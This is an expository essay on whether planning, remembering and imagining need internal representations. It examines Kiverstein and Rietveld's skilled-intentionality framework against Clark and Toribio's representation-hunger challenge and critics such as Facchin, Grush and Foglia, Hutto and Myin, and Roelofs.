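# Kiverstein and Rietveld on explaining planning, imagination and language without internal representations

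## The problem of thinking about what is not there, and the framework used to answer it

Since the 1950s most cognitive scientists have explained thinking as computation, in which a thinker builds, stores and manipulates internal states that represent things in the world. In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* (2018), Kiverstein and Rietveld, two philosophers at the University of Amsterdam, argue that people can think without such representations, even about what is absent, merely possible or abstract. Their account joins two research traditions. Enactive cognitive science begins with how living things keep themselves alive, and treats cognition as something a whole organism does in its surroundings. Ecological psychology, which follows the American psychologist James Gibson, studies how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. In *Scaling-up skilled intentionality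 to linguistic thought* (published online in 2020), they extend the account to language.

Remembering a childhood home shows the difficulty Kiverstein and Rietveld face. A woman on a bus recalls the house she grew up in, which is hundreds of miles away or perhaps gone. Nothing on the bus resembles it. When she used to walk through its rooms, light from the walls and furniture could guide her eyes and feet. Now nothing from the house reaches her, yet she is thinking about that particular house. It seems that something inside her must stand in for it. Representationalists, who hold that internal stand-ins explain cognition, or at least its higher forms, count cases like hers as strong support for their view.

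### Clark and Toribio's challenge

Clark and Toribio (1994) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Doing Without Representing?*, a reply to researchers who had built robots with no central model of the world. One such robot, built by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had three layers of control: one steered it away from obstacles, another sent it wandering in random directions, and a third set distant targets and could suppress the wandering. Brooks concluded that representation was the wrong building block for most of an intelligent system. Clark and Toribio thought he had generalised from the wrong tasks, because his robots could always steer by some signal from their surroundings, while much human and animal thinking has no such signal to guide it.

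Clark and Toribio called the harder tasks "representation-hungry". Some of these tasks involve something absent, which may be elsewhere, in the past or future, or nonexistent. In their example, support from a high-ranking female macaque often decides a fight, and monkeys who groom such a female tend to get her support. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped.

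Other representation-hungry tasks concern targets that are abstract in the sense that their physical signs are too varied to respond to directly, even though the things themselves may be right in front of the thinker. The standard example is the Pope's possessions. His ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, and no feature of the light they reflect marks them as his. Clark and Toribio suggest that anyone who sorts such things must first group very different inputs under a single internal representation, and then use that representation in further thinking.

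Clark and Toribio claimed only a "prima facie" need for representations, that is, a need at first sight, which was a more cautious conclusion than many later readers supposed. They granted that someone might one day find an unexpected explanation that does without representations. Facchin relies heavily on this concession in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026). He reads the challenge as an empirical complaint that opponents of representation had explained some simple behaviour and then drawn a conclusion about all of cognition. On this reading, answering the challenge requires actual explanations of the harder cases. Proving that such explanations are possible in principle would not be enough, because Clark and Toribio had already granted that possibility.

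In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin argue against the stronger claim that absence or abstractness by itself makes representations necessary. They imagine a woman who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. Someone takes the sideboard away, and in the dark she still walks the same curve. If her walking involved no representation of the sideboard before, its removal cannot have created one. They make a similar argument about abstract targets. A hand, a puff of air and a magnet can each move the same small piece of iron, but nobody would say that the iron's movement represents its causes. So an inner state is not a representation merely because many different inputs lead to it. Degenaar and Myin conclude that higher cognition needs representations only if basic cognition already does.

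This refutes the necessity claim, but it explains less about how remembering works, because the woman in the hallway is not thinking about the sideboard. Her habit has merely continued after the sideboard was gone. Degenaar and Myin anticipate this complaint and turn to mental imagery, where the thing imagined is normally absent. They argue that partly re-creating the conditions of seeing need not involve representation if seeing itself involves none, so their argument depends entirely on that premise.

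### What counts as a representation

Clark and Toribio took their definition from the philosopher John Haugeland, who set three conditions. A system that represents must coordinate its behaviour with features of the world that do not always send it a reliable signal. When the signal is missing, something else must stand in for the feature and guide behaviour. This stand-in must also belong to a general scheme that allows the system to form other, related stand-ins systematically. A plant whose leaves follow the sun represents nothing, because the sun itself guides them. Gastric juices may prepare the stomach for food that has not arrived, but Haugeland does not count them as full representations because they belong to no wider scheme.

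Kiverstein and Rietveld keep the central idea and use "representation" for a state of a system whose function is to stand in for something in its absence. Anything that has a function can fail at it. If the woman on the bus remembers her bedroom walls as blue when they were green, her memory is wrong. Philosophers express this by saying that a representation has content, meaning that the world has to be a certain way for the representation to be accurate.

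Representations differ from ordinary effects in that they can be wrong. A footprint, for example, has a cause but cannot misrepresent it. The possibility of error makes the anti-representationalist's job harder, because she has to explain both how people think about absent things and how they can get them wrong, without appealing to an inner state that is itself true or false of those things.

### The Skilled Intentionality Framework

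At a family dinner, the chairs offer a place to sit, the forks a way of eating, and the other people a chance to talk. Gibson called such possibilities for action "affordances". Kiverstein and Rietveld define an affordance as a relation between an aspect of the environment and the abilities available in a form of life. They borrow "form of life" from Ludwig Wittgenstein to mean the regular, settled ways of doing things observable in a group of animals or people. Sitting on chairs to eat, for example, is part of many human forms of life but not of an earthworm's.

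Because the definition refers to the abilities of a group, an affordance can exist for someone who cannot yet use it. In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) give the example of a girl learning to cycle. The bicycle afforded riding before she could ride it, and she knew this from watching other people. Practice let her use this affordance. A toddler still learning to use a knife and fork is in the same position.

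The landscape of affordances is everything that a form of life makes possible, which is a great deal. The dining chair could also serve as firewood, a prop in a party game, or an example in a philosophical argument. The field of affordances is the much smaller part that matters to one person in one situation. A hungry guest reaches for the bread and never thinks of burning the chair. Manners shape the field as well as appetite, so people leave a neighbour's glass alone even though they could drink from it as easily as from their own. *Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances* (van Dijk and Rietveld, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a passenger in a silent train carriage sees a stranger's bottle of water, could drink from it, and goes on typing. The paper treats landscape and field as two views of the same practices, one covering the community's ways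 of acting and the other from the position of a person taking part in them.

An affordance in someone's field prepares her body to act on it before she does so, a state Kiverstein and Rietveld call action readiness. As the family comes to the table, they are already getting ready to pull out chairs, pick up cutlery and answer each other. These states of readiness fit together and last for different lengths of time. The dinner keeps people seated and sociable for an hour, during which a person may use a fork for a second or two. Affordances are nested in this sense, with short activities inside longer ones.

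Grip is how well someone is coping with the situation. If the person in the next chair leans in too close, a diner feels a tension and shifts away until it eases, without having to work out the proper distance. Kiverstein and Rietveld hold that skilled agents tend towards an optimal grip, and that affordances attract or repel these agents depending on how acting on them would affect their grip.

Kiverstein and Rietveld use "skilled intentionality" to mean responding selectively to several relevant affordances at once, in a way that tends to improve one's grip. In philosophy, "intentionality" means the mind's directedness at the world, not intending to do something. Many philosophers have assumed that directedness requires representation, partly because people can think about things that do not exist. Kiverstein and Rietveld reject this assumption. On their account, someone who passes the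 salt while following her brother's story is directed at both without needing an inner description of the table. Her responses can be better or worse, but they are judged by how adequate her grip is, not by whether they are true. Kiverstein and Rietveld accept that people sometimes think in representational ways, but regard this as a special skill learned in social practices.

### From the bacterium to the dinner table

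Kiverstein and Rietveld rely on a thesis of strict continuity to extend their account from things within reach, such as salt and chairs, to things that are not. They argue that higher cognition develops out of lower, non-representational cognition by gradual elaboration. They accept the controversial consequence that our ancestors never needed to construct internal representations. The thesis also rules out a compromise in which enactive theorists explain skilled movement and representationalists explain memory and planning. That division would need a principled line between higher and lower cognition, which Kiverstein and Rietveld think no one can draw.

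Kiverstein and Rietveld start their argument with the bacterium *E. coli*, which tumbles about at random until it comes upon sugar and then swims towards higher concentrations. It also moves away from some harmful substances. They see this as a minimal form of looking ahead, since the bacterium is dealing with possibilities beyond its present location. They call these possibilities "virtual", meaning real but not yet actualised. Sugar counts as food only in relation to bacteria, and they actualise that status only when they swim to it.

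Sugar matters to the bacterium because the bacterium is autonomous. In enactive theory, an autonomous system is a network of processes that produce and sustain one another, each of which would run down on its own. In a living cell, the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together, and the reactions rebuild the membrane. Since the cell can fail to keep itself going, things can be good or bad for it, by a standard that comes from its own organisation. That standard can change, as in Kiverstein and Rietveld's example of a patient who takes a poisonous drug to treat a fatal illness, in slowly rising doses, until his body depends on an amount that would poison anyone else.

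The 2018 paper contrasts living systems with computational systems, which it groups with the thermostat because their goals come from their design. Kiverstein and Rietveld think that computational systems must rely on internal representations and that autonomous systems, which have their own purposes, don't need them.

The second half of that inference is weak. An animal's purposes determine what counts as success for it, but not how it succeeds. An animal that must eat to live might do very well by forming internal representations of the places where it last found food. A representationalist can therefore accept the whole theory of autonomy without giving up any part of representationalism.

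Kiverstein and Rietveld acknowledge that survival also explains too little, since a chess player is held to standards that have hardly anything to do with staying alive. They therefore look for autonomy at higher levels, above all in habits. The nervous system links sensing and moving in a loop, and a pattern of activity that recurs often enough can sustain itself, somewhat as a cell does. Following Francisco Varela, one of the founders of the enactive approach, they describe a person as a bundle of such patterns, which depend on one another. A family dinner draws on habits of shopping, cooking and earning a living, and on what the family has eaten in the past, so someone who sits down to eat is taking part in activities that stretch over weeks and across a town. In another of their examples, an expert ice climber readies herself for the whole route, not only for the next move.

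From the bacterium to the climber, organisms become sensitive to possibilities further away in space and time. Kiverstein and Rietveld think this increase is what distinguishes higher cognition, and they find no stage at which a new, representational kind of process is needed.

### Does a longer reach amount to thinking about something absent?

The bacterium steers by the sugar it is swimming in. The richer sugar further on plays no part, and does not need to, because following the local gradient usually leads there. By Haugeland's conditions, the bacterium is no different from the plant that follows the sun. Its behaviour suits something distant without being about it. The woman on the bus, by contrast, is thinking of one particular house, and she can be wrong about the colour of its walls.

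The macaques are a harder case for both sides. A monkey that avoids a rival because of yesterday's grooming must differ in some way from a monkey that saw nothing. Kiverstein and Rietveld can describe the difference as a changed readiness, in that the rival now repels the monkey and did not before. A representationalist will reply that a stand-in is just a lasting inner change that an absent event produced and that now guides behaviour in its place. The remaining dispute, which the idea of reach does not settle, is whether the changed readiness has the function of standing in for the grooming, and so could misrepresent it, or only makes the monkey's next move more or less suitable.

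Kiverstein and Rietveld have a better resource in the thinker's surroundings, which can provide plenty of information about something absent. Facchin gives the example of Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some sixty kilometres away. She has never learned the route, but she gets there by using station signs, a metro map, her phone and directions from people she asks. Facchin concludes that the challenge rests on the false assumption that when a target is absent, the environment generally fails to supply the information needed to deal with it. He does not claim that Benedetta has no representations in her head. Surroundings also provide information about absent things at home, where the smell from the kitchen indicates that dinner is likely. This is an example of what Rietveld and his co-authors call general ecological information.

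This covers much of everyday life, but not the woman on the bus, who has nothing around her that is relevant to the colour of a bedroom wall. Facchin can treat such cases as exceptions because he is attacking a generalisation about environments. Kiverstein and Rietveld have to account for them, since their thesis is about all of human cognition.

Gradual growth from the bacterium to the person supports Kiverstein and Rietveld less than it may seem to, because both sides can accept continuity. Clark and Toribio ended their own paper by recommending that philosophers replace the choice between representation and no representation with a continuum of many degrees and types. On that picture too, representation comes in little by little, without a sharp break. Kiverstein and Rietveld's continuity is "strict" because they also claim that nothing along the way is an internal stand-in, and to support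 that claim they need an account of the difficult cases.

Kiverstein and Rietveld describe their main aim in 2018 as offering an alternative conceptual framework for these cases, and say that they have not addressed every part of the challenge. Late in the paper they admit that the framework does not yet explain in concrete detail how anyone imagines, remembers or thinks abstractly without representations. They then offer an account of one kind of remembering, but discuss creative imagination and abstract thought only briefly and promise further work. Clark and Toribio had conceded from the start that an explanation without representations was conceivable. The framework makes that possibility more definite, but the explanation they asked for has to come from the details.

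## Planning and designing for what does not yet exist

A plan concerns something that has not happened yet, but people carry it out through ordinary actions with things nearby. Kiverstein and Rietveld give the example of a man at his office who has to catch the 17.30 train from a station across town to be home when his family expects him for dinner. All afternoon the train is absent in Clark and Toribio's sense, because he cannot see or hear it.

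His activities nest inside one another. Getting home for dinner takes up the whole late afternoon. Catching the train is part of getting home, and taking his usual route to the station is part of catching the train. The smallest actions, such as looking at his watch and locking the office door, last a few seconds. The longer activities constrain the shorter ones. Because his family eats at a certain hour, he can't take a later train, so he has to leave the office in time. When he looks at his watch at five o'clock, he therefore gets ready to stand up, whereas at two he would have stayed in his chair.

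Cognitive scientists often describe planning as "decoupled" reasoning, in which the man works on mental stand-ins for the train and the station, out of contact with them, and then acts on the result. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that no part of the process runs independently of his surroundings. Each activity is a readiness to act on something the environment offers, and he keeps adjusting that readiness as events unfold. If his usual street is closed, he turns down another. They take this as further reason to deny any sharp line between higher and lower cognition.

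This does not yet rule out representations. A ship's navigator watches the sea the whole time she uses a chart, so a person can be in constant contact with their surroundings and still consult a stand-in for them. And the man is in contact with his watch, not the train, so Kiverstein and Rietveld need to explain how responding to a watch can be a way of dealing with a train.

### Regularities that usually hold

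The explanation comes from Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition*. Many of Gibson's followers had counted a pattern as information only if it followed from a law of nature. When a person looks out over flat ground, for instance, the horizon crosses every object at the height of her own eyes, so she can tell from the light reaching her whether a branch is above her eye level. Bruineberg and colleagues call this lawful ecological information, meaning that a pattern at one point corresponds one to one with some aspect of the environment at another.

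Kiverstein and Rietveld define general ecological information more broadly, as any regularity in the environment of a form of life in which one aspect makes another likely to occur. Lawful information is the special case in which the first aspect guarantees the second. Their example of the ordinary case is a colleague who makes coffee every morning and puts it in a thermos. The thermos normally affords pouring coffee, but when the colleague is ill, it is empty or contains cold coffee from the day before. People in the office can rely on the connection between the thermos and coffee even though no law of nature underlies it.

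Such regularities can link things that are far apart. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a flat beside the last stop of tram 3 in Amsterdam. Someone who lives there can see the roof of an arriving tram from the window and know that it will leave again in a few minutes. With the curtains drawn, she can still tell from the kitchen clock when to go, because her clock agrees with the driver's and the driver keeps to a timetable. The chain of regularities has to start with something she can perceive, here the light from the clock's hands. Bruineberg and colleagues use "information" to mean only the regularity itself, so nobody has to decode a message about trams from the clock.

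Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thermos holds fresh coffee on 95 mornings out of 100. When someone sees it, there is then a 95 per cent chance of fresh coffee, which satisfies the definition on every morning, including the five without fresh coffee. Those five failures are part of the regularity, so if a woman tilts the thermos over her cup on one of those mornings and nothing comes out, the information was not wrong.

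Bruineberg and colleagues hold that in basic cases only the use of information can be right or wrong. They imagine a brewery that fills a beer can with water by mistake. The light reflected from the can is neither right nor wrong, but a person who drinks from the can expecting beer, or says that it contains beer, is mistaken. They make an exception for things that people produce to carry information. If a factory puts beer labels on cans of soda, the labels misrepresent the contents.

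The woman's error can be described without mentioning content. She was ready to pour coffee, but the situation did not allow it. Her readiness fitted the situation badly, as a key can fit a lock badly without being false. Bruineberg, Seifert and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *Metastable attunement and real-life skilled behavior* that the regularities people use are good enough most of the time but do not guarantee success. A person can therefore do better or worse, as when someone mistimes a kick and misses the ball.

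A representationalist will answer that the pouring failed because the woman took the thermos to be full, and that this is a state with content. He can point to a second woman who tilts the same thermos to find out whether it is empty. Nothing comes out for her either, but she has made no mistake, so the first woman's mistake cannot be only that nothing came out. Kiverstein and Rietveld could reply that the two women were ready for different things. The first had braced her wrist for a full thermos and was already reaching for the milk.

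That reply works for the thermos, but it becomes strained when the error has no effect on what anyone does. If the telephone rings before the first woman pours, and she leaves the room, she was still wrong about the coffee and never finds out. One can say that her readiness would have failed, but only by specifying that it would have succeeded if there had been coffee in the thermos. To a representationalist, a state with success conditions like that already has content. Kiverstein and Rietveld have to insist that the conditions for acting successfully differ from the conditions for being true. That distinction is plausible for pouring coffee, because the woman is about to act, but less plausible for expectations about remote things that nobody is about to act on.

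Plans usually depend on several regularities at once. Suppose catching a train depended on ten of them, and each held 95 times in 100, independently of the others (these numbers are again invented). All ten would hold together only about 60 times in 100, so someone who fixed a plan in advance and followed it without adjusting it would often miss the train. This supports Kiverstein and Rietveld's claim that planners keep adjusting as they go, though a representationalist can say that they are adjusting an inner plan.

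### Architects at work

Bruineberg and colleagues (2018) extend the idea of regularities to design. Architects had built *The End of Sitting*, a rock-like installation in Amsterdam on which visitors lean, stand and hang instead of sitting, and were designing a similar one for Chicago. They had watched people use the first. People in Chicago are on average a little shorter and bigger, but they also lean on things that will support them, so behaviour in Amsterdam was a good guide to behaviour in Chicago. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that imagination of this kind is a form of anticipation, which skill and regularities make possible. They expect the same to be true of science fiction writers who invent whole worlds, but leave that case for further research.

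This explains how the architects could foresee what visitors would do, but it explains less about how anyone arrives at a new design, because no one has past experience of an installation that hasn't been built.

Van Dijk and Rietveld (2020) look most closely at that process in *Situated imagination*. Van Dijk did fieldwork for more than a year at RAAAF, a studio for experimental architecture, and followed the making of one installation over nine months. The installation was for the headquarters of the Mondriaan Fund, a Dutch fund for the visual arts, where people would use it to work, wait and meet without chairs. Van Dijk had access to the whole studio. He took notes and videos, discussed them with Rietveld, and showed the final descriptions to the architects for comment.

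Van Dijk and Rietveld describe one episode of about 30 minutes. In a warehouse, a builder had hung a strip of carpet inside a metal frame so that a person could stand and lean back in it. One of the studio's founding partners thought the pipe holding up the carpet was too long, so the builder shortened it, and the straps then ran closer to horizontal. The architect stepped back, looked at the frame for several seconds, and told the others, "you have to imagine this whole cable is going through the room". In the finished installation, a steel cable would replace the strap, and visitors could walk into it.

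For about ten minutes nobody found a solution. Rietveld, who was there, suggested a metal pillar, and the architect rejected it at once. A junior architect then returned to the idea of fixing the strap higher up. The builder had already tried this and knew that it would pull the carpet askew, but an extra strap below corrected this. People might trip over the lower cable, however, so the architect took out his phone, found a photograph of their cardboard model, and worked out with a colleague that the cable would end between two ramps, where nobody would walk.

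Van Dijk and Rietveld distinguish three timescales: actions lasting seconds, the half-hour test, and the nine months of making the installation. When activities at these scales align, people may experience what they are doing as anticipation. In the warehouse the activities stopped aligning, because a strap that held the carpet well would become a hazard in the Fund's building. This left it unsettled how the larger project could continue, and van Dijk and Rietveld suggest that people experience taking part in such an unsettled process as imaginative. They describe imagining as opening up to further possibilities, such as the extra strap, rather than withdrawing from the situation. Less is unsettled near the end of a project, so an architect trimming the edge of the carpet with scissors can see what needs doing and has little to imagine.

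This adds detail to a suggestion Kiverstein and Rietveld made very briefly in 2018. They compared creative imagination to play, in which people create new possibilities for action, and described it as a kind of exploration. People try things out and look for a pattern in their surroundings until they find one stable enough to act on. This gives them access to new or neglected affordances.

The study does not show that the architects managed this without representations. Van Dijk and Rietveld assume that imagination is not a finished inner state that causes action, and they say they will not argue for this view. Rietveld also co-founded the studio and took part in the episode they interpret. This gave them unusual access, but readers have no outsider's description to compare with theirs.

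The photograph and the cardboard model give their view some support, because the architects used them for work that one might have attributed to a mental picture. But the architect noticed the trouble with the cable before he took out his phone, and in those few seconds neither the cable nor the room was in front of him. Van Dijk's record of the episode fits two descriptions. A representationalist will say that the architect pictured the cable and the room. Van Dijk and Rietveld say that he was responding to the whole process of making the installation, including what he knew of the room from earlier visits.

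### What gives a plan its direction?

The man at the office looks at his watch because he wants to be home for dinner. The regularities that connect his watch with the train do not explain this, since they connect it equally well with dozens of other trains. Bruineberg and colleagues discuss a smaller version of this problem. A fridge is likely to contain milk as well as beer, so something else must determine which one a person responds to. They answer that she is selectively open to the affordances relevant to her.

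Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin, in *Distal Engagement* (*Consciousness and Cognition*, 2020), object that this leaves out long-term intentions. They follow the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie in separating intentions about what to do now, such as opening a door, from distal intentions, which people usually form by deliberating and may take years to carry out. Someone who has decided to save for a house may find an invitation to a new restaurant less appealing than before, although neither her skills nor the restaurant has changed. Similarly, tram 3 would not matter to the woman in the flat unless she already intended to catch it. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin think existing accounts explain how one step leads to the next, but not why this series of steps unfolds rather than another.

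Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin's own remedy is self-directed speech, and it does not treat intentions as representations. People learn in conversation to regulate what they do with one another, and then use the same skill on themselves, as when someone enjoying lunch with a friend reminds herself that she has an appointment and gets up to leave. Deliberating about a house, and reminding oneself of it later, are acts of this kind. They treat the intention as part of this long process of self-regulation, not as a stored description of a goal that guides the process from outside. They accept that people can use sentences to represent things, but argue that producing those sentences need not involve representations.

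The remedy gives intentions a role again but leaves much unexplained. The saver does not talk to herself about the house all day, so something has to prompt the reminder when a friend suggests an expensive dinner but not when he suggests a walk. The reminder is also about a house she does not own and may not have chosen yet. The remedy therefore works only if its account of language can explain how she thinks about that house without an inner representation.

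Kiverstein and Rietveld do not address the house example, but they could give a different answer. In *Skilled we-intentionality* (2021), a paper on how people act together, they argue that citing a person's goals and intentions merely raises the question of why she has them. They quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who wrote that plans and goals only restate the problem of how people direct their actions. Kiverstein and Rietveld propose to explain goals by how a person's many states of readiness organise themselves, without central control, as she deals with her surroundings.

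Kiverstein and Rietveld consider the objection that people often set themselves explicit goals in advance. They reply with the example of a man who has agreed to cook dinner. He knows the dish well and sees that he lacks some of the ingredients, which makes a visit to the supermarket attractive. They call this visit a large-scale affordance, which is familiar in his form of life and organises his smaller actions over a few hours. They add that artists and architects can respond to such affordances over much longer periods, as with an installation that took five years to realise.

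But the example starts with a man who has already agreed to cook. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin wanted to account for this sort of prior commitment, and without it he would not go out to get the missing vegetables. Kiverstein and Rietveld's best reply is that agreeing to cook changed what he was ready to do for the rest of the day, just as deciding to buy a house changes what the saver is ready to do for years.

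Her readiness would have to be very selective. She turns down a restaurant and a cheap holiday, takes on extra shifts, and pays a surveyor without hesitation. These situations have nothing in common except their bearing on the house, and their physical signs vary as much as those of the Pope's possessions. Saving for a house therefore raises the problem of abstractness as well as absence. Her surroundings may help, since a savings account, a monthly transfer and a partner who asks about the balance all keep the plan going. Van Dijk and Rietveld similarly point out that the architects relied on schedules, written plans and models to stay on course.

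### How much the environment supplies

Facchin thinks that representationalists underestimate help of this kind. He finds behind Clark and Toribio's challenge an assumption that environments are generally poor in information about absent or abstract targets. Benedetta's trip to Milan Cathedral is the first of his counterexamples. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Some wasps leave chemical marks on places they have visited, so they don't have to remember them. Even the macaques may have more information available than Clark and Toribio supposed, because closely affiliated monkeys tend to stay near each other, and some signs of dominance are clear enough for untrained human observers to read.

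Facchin considers the objection that Benedetta still has to select the right information, since she follows the signs to the metro and ignores those to the toilets. He replies that this is a question about how her mind works, and he claims only that the information is available. He also points out that selection need not involve representations. A female cricket can find a singing male because her body is built to let through little except his song. Benedetta's case differs because she can read all the signs and would follow other ones on another occasion. She heads for the metro because she intends to see the cathedral, which is a distal intention of the kind Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin found missing.

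Facchin also argues that the challenge would not be serious even if environments were as poor in information as it presupposes. Representationalists commonly hold that the image on the retina is ambiguous, since a ball casts the same image as one twice as large at twice the distance. By their own standards, then, the things people see are abstract. They also hold that signals from a moving body reach the brain too late to control the movement, which by the same standards makes the body absent. Perception and movement would therefore both be representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio granted that researchers had explained some simple cases of perceiving and moving without appealing to representations. If representationalists accept all this, Facchin argues, they must admit that their opponents have been meeting the challenge all along.

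A representationalist could accept the argument that absence and abstractness are too common to mark off the difficult cases, and still object that explaining how a robot avoids walls does not explain how a person saves for a house. Facchin notes that particular kinds of thinking may pose their own problems for anti-representationalists, and regards these as separate from the challenge he is attacking. Although he is an anti-representationalist, he does not claim that either argument shows the view to be right, and neither is meant to explain how people plan without representations.

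## Remembering and imagining, and whether they need an inner model

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro deliberately pictures the New Jersey house where he grew up in the 1970s. He describes its layout, the location of the bathroom and his bedroom decorations, including a Jimi Hendrix poster. He may not have thought about these things for decades, yet he can recall them at will. Kiverstein and Rietveld discuss this example at length because it is so hard for their view to explain. The man catching the 17.30 train could look at his watch, but Shapiro has nothing around him that shows the poster.

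Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that the definition of representation does not settle whether Shapiro needs one to picture the absent house. To claim that he must be in some state that stands in for the house is to assume what is in dispute. The definition specifies what a stand-in would be, but he might be picturing the house by some other means.

### Picturing as pretended perceiving

Gibson suggested that a perceptual system which has become sensitive to certain patterns can also operate when those patterns are not reaching it. Kiverstein and Rietveld build on this. When the young Shapiro looked at his poster, he was ready to act on it in various ways, perhaps to step closer or to press down a loose corner. When he pictures it now, he re-enacts those states of readiness without the poster and without moving. Kiverstein and Rietveld call this pretending to do what he would do in perceiving.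 Their argument has three premises:

1. Perceiving is skilled coordination with affordances, and it has no representational content.
2. Picturing a remembered house is pretending to perceive it, which a person does by re-enacting the states of action readiness involved in perceiving it.
3. Re-enacting a non-representational process does not make it representational.

It follows that picturing the house has no representational content either.

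The argument depends mostly on its claim about perception, as Degenaar and Myin's argument about imagery did. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) reject that claim in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*. They draw on the vision scientist Stephen Palmer to argue that people perceive what a coffee mug affords only after their brains have processed simpler features, such as its shape and colour. Some patients lose the ability to see colour or movement while the rest of their vision stays intact, which suggests that the brain processes these features separately and has to combine them. Many affordances also can't be recognised from an object's appearance alone. A mailbox and a litter bin can look much alike, and a person has to know something about the postal system to see which one can be used to mail a letter.

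Kiverstein and Rietveld can answer the point about mailboxes, because such boxes are regularly connected with the post, and people who grow up with this regularity learn to respond to it. The point about colour and movement is harder to answer. But Schlicht and Starzak accept that the brain's important role does not by itself show that it represents anything. They argue that representation is the most informative account of this processing so far, so a better account could still replace it.

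Someone who grants the premise about perception can still doubt the premise about re-enactment. Suppose a woman disappears while walking home along a canal, and a week later the police ask an actress to walk the same path in a similar coat. The woman's walk represented nothing, but the actress's walk represents it, and does so inaccurately if the coat is the wrong colour. Kiverstein and Rietveld say only that a re-enactment is not a representation just because it is a re-enactment, and this is true. The actress's walk represents the earlier one because of what the police use it for. But Shapiro also uses his re-enactment to tell his readers what the house was like.

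### Turning a block that is not there

Grush and Foglia (2011), in *The limitations of a purely enactive (non-representational) account of imagery*, argue that an enactive account of imagery needs representations of some kind, though these need not be pictures or sentences. Their main evidence comes from mental rotation. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same shape. People took longer to answer the further one shape was turned from the other, as if they were rotating it in their minds.

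There are at least two ways to explain this in terms of re-enactment. The brain might re-create only the person's looking and moving, or it might also re-create the object's behaviour. Grush and Foglia favour the second explanation and call the re-created object a model, meaning a stand-in that a person can interact with in a similar way to the real thing.

The object's behaviour matters because a person's movements alone do not determine what she will see. When a woman turns a wooden block in her hands, her movement brings a hidden face into view, but what that face looks like depends on the block. If she only pretends to turn it, she can twist her wrist in the same way, but she could make the same twist with a cube or an L-shaped block, so something else has to determine which face comes into view.

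Kiverstein and Rietveld consider this objection and deny that she needs an inner model. A model carries information about its target because the two vary together systematically. Kiverstein and Rietveld propose that this correspondence holds between a person's patterns of action readiness and the affordances in the landscape, rather than between something in her head and the world. Working with blocks has tuned her readiness to how they turn, and she can exercise that skill with empty hands. Similarly, a pianist practising on a table top moves her fingers in the right order without any keys, and she does not seem to consult an inner keyboard.

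This reply works fairly well for the block, because blocks are common and all turn in much the same way, but less well for the house. Two things vary together only if a change in one goes with a change in the other, and nothing in Shapiro changes if the present owners strip the bedroom walls. His readiness varied with the house in the 1970s, and he has kept the result, which Kiverstein and Rietveld call a skill and representationalists call a stored model. Either way, it must be very specific, since familiarity with bedrooms in general would let him picture a bedroom, but not one with Jimi Hendrix on the wall. The reply explains how he acquired his ability but leaves open whether what he retained now stands in for the house.

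### Getting the walls wrong

Suppose Shapiro remembers his childhood bedroom walls as blue when they were green. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that when he misremembers, the states he re-enacts don't resemble his childhood experiences. But a lack of resemblance isn't enough to make this a mistake. If he imagined the room in blue for fun, his states would differ from those experiences in the same way, and he wouldn't have got anything wrong.

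Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have an answer that Kiverstein and Rietveld could use. In *Is radically enactive imagination really contentless?*, Facchin describes their example of a person who forms a mental image of a big silver arch. She is wrong if she uses the image to judge what the Arc de Triomphe looks like, but she may well be right if she uses it to judge what the monument would look like in silver. Hutto and Myin conclude that the image itself is neither right nor wrong, and that the error is in the judgement, which depends on language. Shapiro's mistake would likewise be in judging, or writing, that the walls were blue.

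This fits Shapiro's case, since he wrote his memories down. It also makes the account of memory depend on an account of language, which would have to explain his judgement without inner representations. The image still seems to contribute to the error, because the first judgement about the Arc de Triomphe is wrong only in that the arch in the image is silver and the real one is not. Hutto and Myin draw on the work of the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, but he holds that such an image has content, much like the phrase "a big silver arch", and that the person's attitude determines how to apply it. Facchin also thinks that these images have content, by the standards that Hutto and Myin accept.

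### Keeping an image accurate

Hutto and Myin defend radical enactivism, the view that only people who have mastered practices such as making and checking statements can have thoughts with content. If a dog looks for food where it saw someone put it, and the food has since been moved, the dog's behavior no longer fits its surroundings, but on this view the dog has no false belief. Hutto and Myin argue that simple kinds of human imagining, such as mentally rotating a shape or planning the next move in a puzzle, also lack content.

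They grant, for the sake of argument, that such imagining uses inner models, but they deny that the models have content. They compare a model to someone who attends an event in another person's place. The stand-in may have to resemble the absent guest in height or wit, but resembling the guest is not the same as describing him. Hutto (2015), in *Overly enactive imagination?*, had already argued that simple imaginings work through whatever properties enable a person to interact appropriately with things, and that there is no reason to count content among those properties.

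Roelofs, in *Why Imagining Requires Content* (2018), accepts for the sake of argument that a person could use a model without its having content, and asks how the model comes to match its target. Someone rotating a shape in her mind could easily start with the wrong shape, or let it shrink as it turns. To avoid this, she has to notice when the image departs from the shape in ways that matter, and adjust it. The shape therefore sets conditions that the image has to meet. Roelofs argues that these are correctness conditions, which is what Hutto and Myin mean by content.

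Roelofs then adds an attendant to the story of the delegate. All evening the attendant checks whether the delegate still resembles the absent guest and corrects him when he doesn't. It now makes sense to call the delegate's portrayal inaccurate. Roelofs also thinks that content, unlike resemblance alone, explains why the resemblance holds and why people correct some differences and ignore others. For example, nobody minds if an imagined block has no smell.

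Roelofs argues against Hutto and Myin. Kiverstein and Rietveld reject inner models altogether, but the argument also applies to them because it depends on the work of keeping something in line with its target, which a re-enactment needs as much as a model does. For example, Shapiro might first picture the poster beside the door, then remember that a wardrobe stood there and picture the poster on another wall.

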